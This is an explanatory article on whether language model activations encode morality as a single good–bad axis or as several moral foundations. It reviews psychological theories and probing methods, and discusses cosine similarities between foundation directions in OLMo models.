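# One good–bad axis or several moral foundations in language model activations

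## The debate over moral dimensions and how models store concepts

By learning to predict text, large language models pick up much of what people have written about right and wrong. Because a model processes text as numbers, researchers can look inside it for the numbers that change when a passage describes a wrong and ask how many distinct quantities those numbers express.

Most people would condemn both a man who kicks a dog and a teacher who rigs an exam so that a favourite pupil comes first, and most would call the first act cruel and the second unfair. A model processing sentences about these acts might represent both with a single quantity, roughly how bad the act is. It might instead represent cruelty in one case and cheating in the other, with nothing in common between them. Or it might represent both the overall badness and the specific kind of wrong.

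Psychologists have argued for decades about whether human moral judgment rests on one good–bad axis or several foundations, and researchers who study language models have borrowed their categories from that debate. Most of the evidence on models dates from 2026. It comes from open-weight models with about 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the values set during training), which anyone can download and inspect.

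### Moral foundations theory

*Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) divides theorists of morality into monists, who think one basic value underlies every moral judgment, and pluralists, who think there are several. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology in the 1960s, was a monist who thought the basic value was justice. Carol Gilligan replied that care was a separate ethic that could not be derived from justice. Richard Shweder found that people in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar also moralized duty, respect and purity, which are hard to fit into a psychology based on individual rights.

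Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph built on this work in 2004 with an analogy from taste. Cuisines differ widely, but they all have to please tongues with the same few kinds of receptor. Haidt and Joseph looked for the moral equivalent of these receptors in concerns that appear in moral codes around the world and for which biologists already had an evolutionary explanation. They settled on five, which Graham and colleagues describe as follows.

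| Foundation | Problem it helped our ancestors solve | Characteristic emotions | Related virtues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | Protecting and caring for children | Compassion for the victim, anger at the perpetrator | Caring, kindness |
| Fairness/cheating | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Anger, gratitude, guilt | Fairness, justice, trustworthiness |
| Loyalty/betrayal | Forming cohesive coalitions | Group pride, rage at traitors | Loyalty, patriotism, self-sacrifice |
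| Authority/subversion | Forging useful relationships within hierarchies | Respect, fear | Obedience, deference |
| Sanctity/degradation | Avoiding communicable disease | Disgust | Temperance, chastity, piety, cleanliness |

Kicking a dog falls under care, and rigging an exam falls under fairness. Some authors call sanctity "purity". Haidt later proposed liberty/oppression as a sixth foundation, and Graham and colleagues expected the list to keep changing, so some studies of language models use five foundations and others use six.

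Graham and colleagues hold that the foundations are innate, meaning "organized in advance of experience", and that culture then changes them heavily. A girl in a traditional Hindu household who bows daily to her elders develops a fine sense of rank that a girl in a secular American household may never acquire, though both began with the same readiness to learn it. The argument for having several foundations is partly evolutionary. Nursing an infant, spotting a cheat and avoiding an infection are different problems. Animals have no general-purpose digestion organ because specialized organs did the job better, and Graham and colleagues see no reason to expect a general-purpose organ of moral judgment either.

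The theory also sorts the foundations into two groups. Care and fairness (and liberty, where researchers include it) are the individualizing foundations, which protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are the binding foundations, which hold groups together. The grouping is well known largely because of its link to politics. Across 12 world regions, Graham and colleagues report that conservatism correlates negatively with endorsement of care (−0.20 on average) and fairness (−0.32), and positively with loyalty (0.37), authority (0.48) and sanctity (0.49). The respondents were internet users answering in English, so the samples are more Westernized than the regions' general populations. The grouping predicts that a language model's representation of care should resemble its representation of fairness more than its representation of loyalty.

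### Dyadic morality

The main monist rival today gives harm the central role that Kohlberg gave justice. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, proposed that people judge acts against a mental template of two minds, an intentional agent and a suffering patient. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, conceded that the claims made at that time went beyond the evidence, and restated the theory more carefully. Gray has since kept to the central thesis, and Deseret News (2025) summarizes his book *Outraged* as arguing that perceived harm is at the core of all moral judgments.

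Schein and Gray open with an example in which a man intentionally "gished" a little girl and she cried. The verb is invented, so readers don't know what he did, yet they condemn it at once. Schein and Gray infer that readers are responding to the structure of the sentence, in which an agent acts on purpose and a vulnerable patient suffers. They call this structure harm. It comes in degrees, and people perceive it intuitively, so an act can seem harmful to one culture and innocent to another. On their account, condemnation also requires that the act break a norm and provoke negative feeling, but these two conditions aren't enough without harm. An adult who spits in his own soup at a restaurant before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but few people would call him immoral in the way they would call a thief immoral.

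Pluralists have long answered with "harmless wrongs", stories about acts such as consensual incest that hurt nobody but that people still object to. Schein and Gray think these stories prove little. The researchers who wrote them declared the acts harmless, but participants see substantial harm in them. The stories are also very odd, and oddness by itself makes an act seem more wrong. Earlier studies gave people ample time to reason, but experiments that measure intuitive reactions find that people perceive harm in these acts too. Schein and Gray conclude that judging an act harmless is what takes effort.

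Schein and Gray accept that people moralize loyalty, purity and order, but treat these as values whose violation leads people to expect concrete harm. Their example is Anita Bryant, the American campaigner who held that gay rights would destroy children's souls, then the family and finally the nation. On this view, the foundations are labels for kinds of values, much as genres are labels for kinds of music. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Schein and Gray go further and claim to have disconfirmed moral foundations theory "on its own terms", because their experiments used its stimuli and definitions.

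Graham and colleagues had already criticized the 2012 version of the harm account. They call it Procrustean, after the mythical host who stretched or trimmed his guests to fit the bed, because it drops whatever it cannot explain and stretches "harm" to cover everything else that people think bad. The complaint has some force, because Schein and Gray count spiritual defilement as a kind of damage. If harm can be anything a person disapproves of, the claim that all immorality involves harm is no longer an empirical finding. Schein and Gray can answer that they ask participants to rate harm and wrongness separately, and that perceived harm distinguishes immoral acts from merely unpleasant ones. But they also hold that perceived harm and moral judgment influence each other, so that judging an act wrong makes it look more harmful. A high correlation between the two ratings is therefore equally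 consistent with their theory and with the pluralist view that people cite harm afterwards to justify their judgments.

Graham and colleagues cite a more telling experiment by Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe, which compared judgments of assault and incest, each either intentional or accidental. Intention was central to how people judged the assault but mattered much less for the incest. If people judged both acts using a single template with an intentional agent at its centre, intention should matter in both. But the comparison rests on one pair of acts, and incest is the sort of strange case that Schein and Gray distrust. Graham and colleagues also point to studies in which a bad smell or a dirty room made moral judgments harsher. These findings count against a theory built on harm alone, but less against the 2018 version, which already gives negative feeling a role. Gray, MacCormack and colleagues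 (2022) developed the role of feeling further in *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*. They separated gut arousal from the appraisal of a thing as disgusting, to try to fit disgust and purity into a harm-based theory.

### Questionnaires and brain scans

Human data support something between the two pure positions. For *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) gave a pool of statements to 3,902 people in 19 nations and chose 36 of them for a new questionnaire, including "I believe chastity is an important virtue". They then used factor analysis, which looks for sets of answers that rise and fall together, and found six dimensions. Fairness split into equality, the wish that everyone get the same, and proportionality, the wish that people get what they earn. Across the 19 nations these two correlated at only 0.21 on average, from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47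 in the United Arab Emirates. The rigged exam mainly violates proportionality, so even "fairness" may be too broad a name for what a model would have to represent. The six dimensions fit the data fairly well, though the average across countries on a standard index of fit, reported in the supplement, was 0.89, and researchers usually want at least 0.90.

The dimensions overlap a good deal, but some pairs overlap much more than others. In a further study of 1,410 people, mostly Americans, Atari and colleagues compared scores on the new questionnaire with scores on its predecessor. New loyalty scores correlated almost as strongly with old authority scores (0.67) as with old loyalty scores (0.70). New care scores correlated at 0.57 with old care and 0.45 with old fairness, but at almost exactly zero with old loyalty, authority and sanctity.

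That looks like the split between the individualizing and binding groups, which is sharp in American data but rare elsewhere. When Atari and colleagues mapped how the six foundations cluster in each of the 19 nations, they found a single cluster in 16 of them and two clusters in Ireland, New Zealand and Peru. In Ireland and New Zealand, care and equality stood apart from the rest, as the theory predicts, whereas in Peru equality and purity did. A model that failed to separate the two groups would therefore differ from the American pattern but fit the pattern in most of the 19 nations. Questionnaires of this kind also measure which values people endorse, and two values can go together in a population because of religion or politics even if the mind handles them quite differently.

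Brain imaging measures moral processing more directly. In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023) had 64 people judge short stories, some describing violations of a moral foundation and others breaches of mere convention. A region-by-region analysis showed that moral stories activated areas people use to reason about other minds, regardless of the foundation violated. An analysis of patterns across the cortex found a distinct pattern for each foundation. The shared regions fit Gray's emphasis on perceived minds, and the distinct patterns fit the pluralist view. Both camps can accept these results, because Graham and colleagues never expected the five foundations to occupy separate brain regions, and Schein and Gray never denied that a betrayal differs from a beating. Other researchers have since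 compared brain data with the activations of language models.

### Activations, directions and probes

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) extend the dispute to language models, asking whether a model trained on human writing divides morality into separate dimensions or reduces it to one axis of harm. An early hint of a single axis came in 2022, when Schramowski and colleagues reported a "moral direction" in sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model produces for whole sentences.

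A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes a result from the list and those of earlier tokens, then adds that result to the list. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the activation. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each list. The larger OLMo-2 7B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list.

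Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 2,048 numbers fix a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. At every layer, a model's activation for each token is a point in that space, so researchers must choose how to represent a whole passage as one point. Yu and colleagues use the activation at the last token, while Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, averages the activations over all tokens.

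A single number in the list rarely corresponds to a single concept. Researchers look instead for a direction, a line through the space along which passages move as some property grows. They write a direction as a vector **v** of length 1. The score of an activation **h** along it is the projection

**v** · **h** = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ,

which is large and positive when the activation lies far out in that direction and negative when it lies the opposite way. That concepts correspond to directions at all is a hypothesis, though one with a fair record. Other researchers have found, for instance, that one direction governs whether certain chat models refuse a request.

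There are two common ways to find a direction. One is the difference in means, which is the average activation for passages about cruelty minus the average for a contrasting set, scaled to length 1. The other is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes **w** · **h** + b, where **w** is a list of weights and b a constant, and labels a passage "cruelty" if the result is positive and "not cruelty" if it is negative. Training adjusts **w** and b to make as many labels correct as possible. Most researchers then report the accuracy and discard the weights, but Reblitz-Richardson keeps them because **w** scaled to length 1 is itself a direction. He trains a probe for each of six foundations at each of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B, which gives 96 directions to compare. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activation and easy to extract, but not whether the model uses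 it, so researchers also intervene on directions while a model runs.

Cosine similarity is the usual measure for comparing two directions. For vectors of length 1, it is **u** · **v**, which equals 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A cosine of 0.2 is large in 2,048 dimensions, even though the corresponding angle of about 78 degrees looks nearly perpendicular. Two directions chosen at random in that space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero (the standard deviation is 1/√2048), so 0.2 is about ten times what chance would give. Chance is a lenient standard, however, because activations do not fill their space evenly and probes built by the same method can share features unrelated to morality. A fair test therefore compares the moral directions with non-moral ones built in the same way.

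### Three geometries

When each moral foundation is represented by one direction, the debate between monists and pluralists becomes a question about the angles between those directions. Reblitz-Richardson distinguishes three outcomes by the average cosine between pairs of foundation directions.

In a collapse, the average cosine between the foundation directions approaches 1. The care and fairness directions are then practically the same line, and the model places the kicked dog and the rigged exam on it without recording what kind of wrong each is. In isolation, the average is close to 0. The model represents each foundation separately, and a high score for cruelty implies nothing about scores on the other foundations. Reblitz-Richardson uses "integration" for the case in between, where the directions are clearly distinct but have positive cosines with one another, and some pairs are closer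 than others. The part the directions have in common is called the shared component.

Schein and Gray's theory does not predict collapse, nor does Graham and colleagues' theory predict isolation. Questionnaire scores for the foundations correlate in people, so a pluralist should expect some positive cosines. If foundations are like musical genres, a monist should expect distinct directions too. A model that can tell jazz from opera presumably has some way to represent the difference, but this does not mean that music has no common basis. Yu and colleagues take the separability they find as support for pluralism over harm-based accounts. Separability does rule out a model that represents only harm, but it is compatible with Schein and Gray's theory, which includes many varieties of perceived harm.

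Integration also shows how a model could hold a general good–bad axis and separate foundation directions at the same time. Let **s** be a shared direction, for example moral valence, meaning how morally good or bad something is, with the bad end positive. Give each foundation a further direction of its own, **d**, perpendicular to **s** and to those of the other foundations. Suppose the direction a probe finds for each foundation is a mixture:

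**u** = a**s** + √(1 − a²) **d**.

The cosine between any two such mixtures is a². If a is 0.5, every pair of foundation directions has a cosine of 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees, even though all the directions share a substantial component.

Suppose the activation for the kicked dog scores 4 on the shared axis, 3 on the part specific to care and 0 on the part specific to fairness. It then scores about 4.6 on the care direction and 2 on the fairness direction. For the rigged exam, which is equally bad but unfair instead of cruel, the two scores are reversed. Both acts score on both directions, but each scores higher on its own. A researcher could therefore report one moral quantity or several from the same activations, depending on whether they looked only at the shared axis or only at the parts specific to each foundation.

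The arithmetic does not show what **s** represents. It could be moral valence, or it could be moral relevance, meaning whether a passage concerns morality at all, regardless of the verdict. A probe trained to tell moral sentences from neutral ones could pick up moral relevance. **s** could also be something less moral, such as unpleasantness or strong emotion. Schein and Gray's theory would favour an axis of perceived harm, and their soup-spitter suggests a way to tell harm from unpleasantness. He is disgusting and breaks a norm, but he has no victim, so he should score close to an ordinary diner on an axis of harm and well above one on an axis of unpleasantness.

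## How a moral direction is computed and what it measures

Every method for finding a moral direction compares two sets of texts, one that has some moral property and one that lacks it. Researchers run both sets through the model and look for the direction that separates their activations. Features common to both sets cancel out, so the direction reflects all the differences between them, including unintended ones. Researchers who report a "care direction" or a "moral direction" have used very different contrasts, and the choice of contrast affects what the direction represents and how close it lies to other reported directions.

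### From texts to a direction

The texts are usually single sentences, and researchers try to match the two sets on everything except the property of interest. Reblitz-Richardson uses 40 pairs for each of six foundations. Each pair has a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. A companion paper that uses the same pairs, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), gives the example "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Reblitz-Richardson computes directions from 32 of the 40 pairs and keeps the other 8 for testing.

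For a sentence of m tokens, researchers take either the last token's activation or the average:

**h** = **h**ₘ  or  **h** = (**h**₁ + **h**₂ + … + **h**ₘ) / m.

A token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole sentence. But much of that activation serves to predict the next word. Averaging over all the tokens gives every word some weight. In the example pair, "She" has the same activation in both sentences because the verb comes later, so the activations first differ at "betrayed" and "greeted". Each sentence's average includes the activation at its verb, which makes averaging more sensitive to individual words than using the last token, especially in early layers.

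If **μ**₁ and **μ**₂ are the average activations of the two sets, and ‖ ‖ denotes the length of a vector, the difference in means gives the direction

**v** = (**μ**₁ − **μ**₂) / ‖**μ**₁ − **μ**₂‖.

A linear probe takes more work. It converts its score **w** · **h** + b into a probability that the text belongs to the first set,

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + b)),

and training raises the probability of the correct label step by step. Reblitz-Richardson runs through the training examples 50 times. The direction is then

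**v** = **w** / ‖**w**‖.

The constant b sets the threshold between the two labels and has no effect on the direction.

### Four ways to choose the contrast

For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson contrasts moral sentences with neutral partners on the same subjects, so topic and grammar largely cancel. A betrayal still differs from a greeting in that it concerns morality, concerns loyalty in particular, and is bad and upsetting. A direction computed this way mainly measures moral relevance. It also points towards "bad" if most of the moral sentences describe violations, but valence averages out if good and bad deeds are equally common. Reblitz-Richardson reports that neutral sentences with stray moral content raise the cosines between foundations, and he used a language model to screen them out.

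Yu and colleagues contrast moral violations with breaches of social convention. They started from a published set of one-sentence vignettes and used a language model to expand it to roughly 200 for each of five foundations and for convention. In one of the new care vignettes, a girl points and smirks at a stranger who has dropped a phone on a train. In a survey, 39 people rated the wrongness of the new vignettes at 3.31 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the 3.45 for the originals. Because the convention vignettes also describe behavior that people disapprove of, the contrast cancels some of the disapproval, and each resulting direction mostly reflects what makes a breach moral and which foundation it violates. Yu and colleagues write that these directions encode a foundation's "presence", which is a form of moral relevance.

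They also checked whether the vignettes differed in emotional tone, using VADER, which scores text from a list of positive and negative words. The loyalty vignettes averaged +0.21, the convention vignettes +0.01 and the authority vignettes −0.19. Because the foundations did not all shift negatively, Yu and colleagues conclude that their contrasts are unlikely to reflect one shared axis of negative feeling. This is weak evidence because VADER scores wording. It rated descriptions of disloyalty as more positive than descriptions of bad manners, so its scores evidently did not reflect what was wrong with the disloyal acts. The vignettes could still share an axis of moral badness that VADER cannot detect.

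Yu and colleagues also compute directions by contrasting one foundation with the others. Both sets of texts describe moral violations, so the subtraction cancels moral relevance, and it also cancels valence if the violations are about equally bad. The resulting direction distinguishes only the kinds of wrong that texts describe. It can't be used to test whether the foundations share a moral component, because the subtraction would remove any such component.

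A contrast between virtue and vice measures valence instead. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, wrote pairs of sentences with the same opening and opposite endings. After "At the animal shelter," for instance, the speaker either shows compassion by volunteering or shows apathy by ignoring the animals. For each foundation k, they computed

**V**ₖ = **μ**(virtue, k) − **μ**(vice, k)

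from last-token activations at layer 17 of a Llama-3.1 model. Both endings concern care, so relevance and the foundation should cancel and leave the difference between good and bad. But Hu and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3 Pro write the sentences around words from a dictionary of moral terms, so each virtuous ending contains a word like "compassion" and each vicious one a word like "cruel". These words differ in pleasantness as well as in morality, and the contrast cannot tell the two apart.

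Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, also measure valence, but without separating acts by foundation. They subtract the average activation for 48 bad acts from the average for 48 good acts. The good acts include smuggling clean water into a war-torn city, and the bad ones include setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. The subtraction gives a single direction for morality as a whole, so there are no angles between foundations to measure. The sentences are not in matched pairs, so any topic more common among the bad acts than the good ones could influence the direction.

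Cho and colleagues tested their direction on 464 further scenarios that people had rated for morality. Scores along the direction correlated with the ratings but not with the sizes of animals, the temperatures of American states or the wetness of weather, so the direction does not simply measure magnitude. However, none of these controls is emotional, and Cho and colleagues caution that their direction may combine several features, since moral wrongs are also negative in a general sense.

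### An illustration with invented activations

A toy model shows how much these choices matter. The numbers are invented. Suppose every neutral sentence has the activation 0, and every sentence about foundation k has the activation

**h** = **r** + p**g** + **d**ₖ,

where **r** represents moral relevance, **g** represents moral valence with the good end positive, and **d**ₖ is specific to the foundation. All these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The number p is +1 for a virtue and −1 for a vice. The toy model therefore has one relevance axis, one good–bad axis and a separate axis for each of five foundations, and there is no dispute about what it represents.

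Subtracting vices from virtues within care gives

(**r** + **g** + **d**ₖ) − (**r** − **g** + **d**ₖ) = 2**g**.

The same subtraction within fairness gives 2**g**, so the two directions coincide. If a researcher instead subtracts neutral text from an equal mixture of virtues and vices, valence averages out and **r** + **d**ₖ remains. The vectors for two foundations then share only **r**, so their dot product is 1, and each has length √2, which makes the cosine 1/2. If the researcher uses only vices, the vectors share both **r** and −**g**, and the cosine rises to 2/3.

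| Contrast | What remains for foundation k | Cosine between any two foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue minus vice | 2**g** | 1 |
| Equal mix of virtues and vices minus neutral text | **r** + **d**ₖ | 0.5 |
| Violations only minus neutral text | **r** − **g** + **d**ₖ | 0.67 |
| One foundation minus the mean of the other four | **d**ₖ minus the mean of the other four **d** vectors | −0.25 |

The same activations can therefore support opposite conclusions. Subtracting vice from virtue gives a single moral axis, which might seem to show that the monists are right. Subtracting the other foundations from each one gives five directions that point away from one another, which looks like extreme pluralism. Contrasts with neutral text give an intermediate pattern, which Reblitz-Richardson calls integration.

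The cosine in the last row is negative because the five difference vectors add up to zero when each foundation serves as part of the contrast for the others. If the vectors have equal lengths and a common cosine c, the squared length of their sum is proportional to 5 + 20c, which is zero only if c = −1/4. The same calculation gives −1/5 for six foundations. Slightly negative cosines with this contrast therefore don't show whether the foundations oppose one another.

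A shared contrast set can also create similarity. Suppose breaches of convention have the activation −**g** + **c**, where **c** is another perpendicular vector of length 1 that represents convention. Subtracting them from moral violations cancels valence and leaves **r** + **d**ₖ − **c**. Every foundation's direction now contains −**c** in place of −**g**, so the cosine is 2/3, the same as for violations minus neutral text.

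Reblitz-Richardson demonstrated this effect in OLMo-2 1B with six concepts unrelated to morality, including tense and topic. Their directions had a mean cosine of 0.53 when he contrasted all six with the same 40 neutral statements, but close to zero when he contrasted each concept with its own matched neutral sentences. Yu and colleagues subtract the same set of convention vignettes from every foundation, so their five directions probably share a component for the same reason.

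The contrast between virtue and vice can still be useful for comparing foundations. In the toy model, this contrast gives a cosine of 1 only because there is a single good–bad axis. Suppose each foundation also had its own version of good and bad, so that a sentence had the activation **r** + p(**g** + **t**ₖ) + **d**ₖ, where **t**ₖ is another perpendicular vector of length 1. Subtracting vice from virtue would then leave 2(**g** + **t**ₖ), and the cosine between foundations would fall to 1/2. This contrast can therefore show whether the model represents kindness and fairness as good in the same way, while the contrast between foundations shows whether the model distinguishes them at all.

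### How the method of estimation changes the angles

The angle between two foundations' directions depends on how researchers calculate them, even with the same texts and the same contrast. Reblitz-Richardson compared methods on his moral and neutral pairs. At layer 0 of OLMo-2 1B, the mean cosine between foundations was 0.41 with the difference in means and 0.22 with probe weights. For a single foundation, the directions from the two methods had a cosine of only about 0.7. He suggests that the difference in means captures more of what the foundations share, while probe weights capture more of what is specific to each.

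The difference in means measures only how far apart the two sets are, on average, along each axis. A classifier can give a different direction because it also accounts for how much the texts vary along each axis, since a noisy axis predicts the label less reliably. In the simplest case, where both sets have the same bell-shaped spread and the axes are uncorrelated, the best linear classifier divides the difference in means along each axis by the variance along that axis.

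Suppose the moral sentences in the toy model are an equal mix of virtues and vices, and activations vary twice as much along **r** as along the **d** vectors. The difference in means is still **r** + **d**ₖ, with a cosine of 0.5 between foundations, but the probe's weights are proportional to ½**r** + **d**ₖ, which lowers the cosine to 0.2. Both cosines are correct, but they differ because the difference in means describes where the moral sentences lie, while the probe's weights describe how best to pick them out. Yu, Hu and Cho and their colleagues all use the difference in means, so their directions should contain more of any shared component than probe weights from the same texts would.

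The probe directions are also least reliable at layer 0. Reblitz-Richardson redrew his training pairs at random 200 times and retrained each probe to see how far its direction moved. At layer 0, the new directions had an average cosine with the original between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the foundation, below the 0.8 he requires for a stable direction. Nearly all the directions meet that threshold from layer 6 onwards. This random error tends to lower the cosines between foundations, because the errors in two independently trained probes have little in common. It could therefore account for some of the gap between 0.41 and 0.22.

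Reblitz-Richardson also tried a third method, which failed. He subtracted the neutral activation from the moral one in each pair, then took the first principal component of these differences, the axis along which they vary most. It accounted for only 8–11% of the variance, classified sentences poorly and aligned only weakly with the probe directions (absolute cosines of 0.07 to 0.26). He blames the small sample, since 32 pairs are very few in a space of 2,048 dimensions. The method may also be unsuitable, because standard software subtracts the average difference before it calculates principal components, and the difference in means relies on that average. In the toy model, care sentences vary in whether they describe virtues or vices, so the first principal component would be valence, even though the texts were meant to isolate care from neutral content.

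### The limits of probe accuracy

Reblitz-Richardson's probes for all six foundations reach 100% accuracy on test sentences at their best layer in OLMo-2 1B. Researchers commonly cite such accuracy as evidence that a model represents a concept, but it would be the same whether the foundation directions coincided, were at right angles or fell somewhere in between. Each probe only has to separate its own foundation from neutral text, which it could do using either a single number for "moral" shared by all six probes or a separate, unrelated number for its own foundation.

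Accuracy in telling foundations apart is more informative. Hu and colleagues trained one probe to sort sentences into ten classes, the virtue and vice of each of five foundations. At layer 17 it was right 65.6% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. A probe could hardly reach that accuracy if the model represented only one moral quantity. But the result is compatible with a common good–bad axis. In the toy model, the virtue-minus-vice direction is the same for every foundation, yet a linear probe could sort the ten classes perfectly by using **g** for the polarity and the **d** vectors for the foundation. The classes may also differ in topic, with more injuries under care and more teams and nations under loyalty, so a probe could tell them apart even if the model did not represent different kinds of wrong.

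High accuracy on the training sentences is also easy to achieve, because a flat boundary in 2,048 dimensions can almost always separate 64 sentences into two groups, even if the labels are assigned at random. Only accuracy on new sentences is informative, and Reblitz-Richardson has 16 of those per foundation. A perfect score on 16 sentences is consistent with a true accuracy as low as about 79%, so he takes his results to show that the foundations are easy to decode and does not rely on the exact percentages.

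Individual words can account for much of a probe's success. In the companion paper, Reblitz-Richardson trained a simple classifier that saw only which words each sentence contained, and it scored 0.86 on the moral and neutral pairs. The word "betrayed", for example, is usually enough to identify a moral sentence. He therefore wrote 200 more pairs in which the action stays the same and the verdict depends on context, such as lying to one's parents to protect a brother or to humiliate him. The pairs followed four patterns, and he trained each probe on three of them and tested it on the fourth. Accuracy averaged 0.848 with activations from OLMo-2 1B and 0.598 with words alone. This is good evidence that the activations encode a moral verdict that goes beyond vocabulary. The result doesn't show how many moral dimensions there are, because the probe had to learn only one distinction.

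Poor accuracy can also mislead, because a probe's threshold can fail on new text while its direction still works. When Reblitz-Richardson applied his probes to short narratives about moral dilemmas, those for authority and loyalty performed close to chance. Yet for every foundation, the dilemma scored higher along the probe's direction than its neutral partner in more than 95% of pairs. The style of the text had shifted the scores up or down, so the old threshold b no longer fell between the two groups. In other cases the direction itself fails on new text. When Yu and colleagues tested their vectors on Reddit posts, moral posts scored lower than the non-moral baseline at 33% of the layers of the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over foundations.

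Accuracy also stops changing long before the activations do. Reblitz-Richardson followed OLMo-2 1B through its first 36,000 training steps and found that a general moral probe's accuracy levelled off at about 95% by step 4,000. He also trained copies of the step-1,000 model on three kinds of text: fables and fairy tales, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and the works of Darwin. The probes' best accuracies were nearly identical, at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.75, but when he added random noise to the activations, accuracy collapsed soonest in the copy trained on moral statements. The difference shrank by about two-thirds once he allowed for that copy's smaller activations. Between steps 5,000 and 36,000 of the original training, the accuracy of the six foundation probes stayed between 0.96 and 0.98, while their directions moved further apart on average, with the mean cosine between them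 falling from 0.34 to 0.29.

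## Six foundation directions and the component they share

Reblitz-Richardson measured the angles between six foundation directions in three models from Ai2. In all three, the directions were integrated, meaning that they were clearly distinct but shared a component. His control experiments help show where that component comes from but don't establish what it represents.

### The models and the sentences

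OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-2 7B are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The third model, OLMoE-1B-7B, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers contains 64 small networks called experts and uses eight of them for each token, so about 1.3 billion of the model's 6.9 billion parameters are active at a time. All three are base models, which were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or refuse requests, so any moral structure in their activations comes from pretraining.

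Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the sentence pairs from hand-written examples. Automated checks compared the two sentences in each pair for length and meaning, searched for moral keywords and removed duplicates. Reblitz-Richardson drew his 240 pairs from a pool of 1,200. With 32 training pairs per foundation, each probe has 2,049 parameters (2,048 weights and a constant) fitted to only 64 sentences, so the reliability of the angles matters as much as their size.

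### The angles

In layers 6 to 15 of OLMo-2 1B, where the directions are most stable, the mean cosine over the 15 pairs of foundations lies between 0.23 and 0.27. At layer 7 the individual cosines are:

| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Care** | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| **Fairness** | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **Liberty** | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
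| **Loyalty** | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| **Authority** | | | | | 0.30 |

The mean cosine is 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. The lowest cosine, between care and authority, is more than eight times the typical size for two random directions in 2,048 dimensions. The mean hardly changes with depth, but the spread does. At layer 15 the mean is again 0.26, while the cosines range from 0.14 between fairness and sanctity to 0.42 between loyalty and authority.

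If each foundation direction mixes one shared direction with a part of its own, a mean cosine of 0.26 implies that about a quarter of each direction, measured by squared length, is shared. The other three quarters include both the part specific to the foundation and random error from the small sample.

The resampling test, or bootstrap, gives a rough estimate of that error. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the layer 7 probes on training pairs redrawn with repeats allowed, the average cosine between the new and original directions was 0.81 to 0.84, depending on the foundation. That passes his threshold of 0.8, but a cosine of 0.82 is still an angle of 35 degrees.

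Because such errors lower the cosines between foundations, the true overlap is probably larger than 0.26. If each measured direction has a cosine of 0.82 with the direction that unlimited text would give, and the errors for different foundations are unrelated, then the measured cosine is 0.82² times the true one, so the true mean is about 0.39. But such errors could hardly make nearly identical directions look this different, because a true cosine of 0.95 would appear as 0.26 only if the measured directions had a cosine of about 0.52 with the true ones.

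The shared component is already present at layer 0, where the mean cosine is 0.22. The model has had little chance by then to combine words into a judgment about the whole sentence, and the moral and neutral sentences in a pair typically differ in one loaded word, such as "betrayed". Some of the shared component may therefore come from moral vocabulary. The companion paper has 200 pairs that keep the action fixed and change the verdict through context, which could test this if they were sorted by foundation. Reblitz-Richardson sorted them by sentence pattern, so they do not show whether the foundations still share a component without the loaded words.

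Results from the other two models are similar. The mean cosine ranges from 0.22 to 0.29 across the layers of OLMoE and from 0.19 to 0.24 across those of OLMo-2 7B. The figures for the 7B model are lower, perhaps partly because its directions are noisier. Only 110 of its 192 directions (57%) pass the stability threshold, compared with 70 of 96 (73%) in the 1B model, and its fairness direction passes at 7 of 32 layers.

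### Two control experiments

A positive cosine could come from the method, since all six probes learn to separate marked sentences from plain ones. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson built directions for six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register (how formal the wording is), grammaticality, tense, number and topic. He used the same model, kind of probe and number of training pairs, and paired each sentence with its own matched sentence.

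The mean cosine between the six non-moral directions was 0.013. Their probes reached 100% accuracy, so failure to learn does not explain the low cosine. Training six probes on small sets of matched pairs evidently does not produce a shared component by itself.

When he contrasted all six concepts with one shared set of neutral statements instead, the mean cosine rose to 0.53. A short calculation shows why the effect is so large. Let **a**₁ and **a**₂ be the average activations for two concepts and **n** the average for the neutral statements, and suppose all three are perpendicular and of length 1. Then

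(**a**₁ − **n**) · (**a**₂ − **n**) = **n** · **n** = 1.

Each difference has length √2, so their cosine is 1/2. The two concepts have nothing in common, and the similarity comes entirely from subtracting the same **n** from each.

| Concepts | Neutral sentences | Mean cosine | Range from resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six non-moral concepts | Matched partners | 0.013 | 0.005 to 0.020 |
| Six moral foundations | Matched partners | 0.24 | 0.22 to 0.25 |
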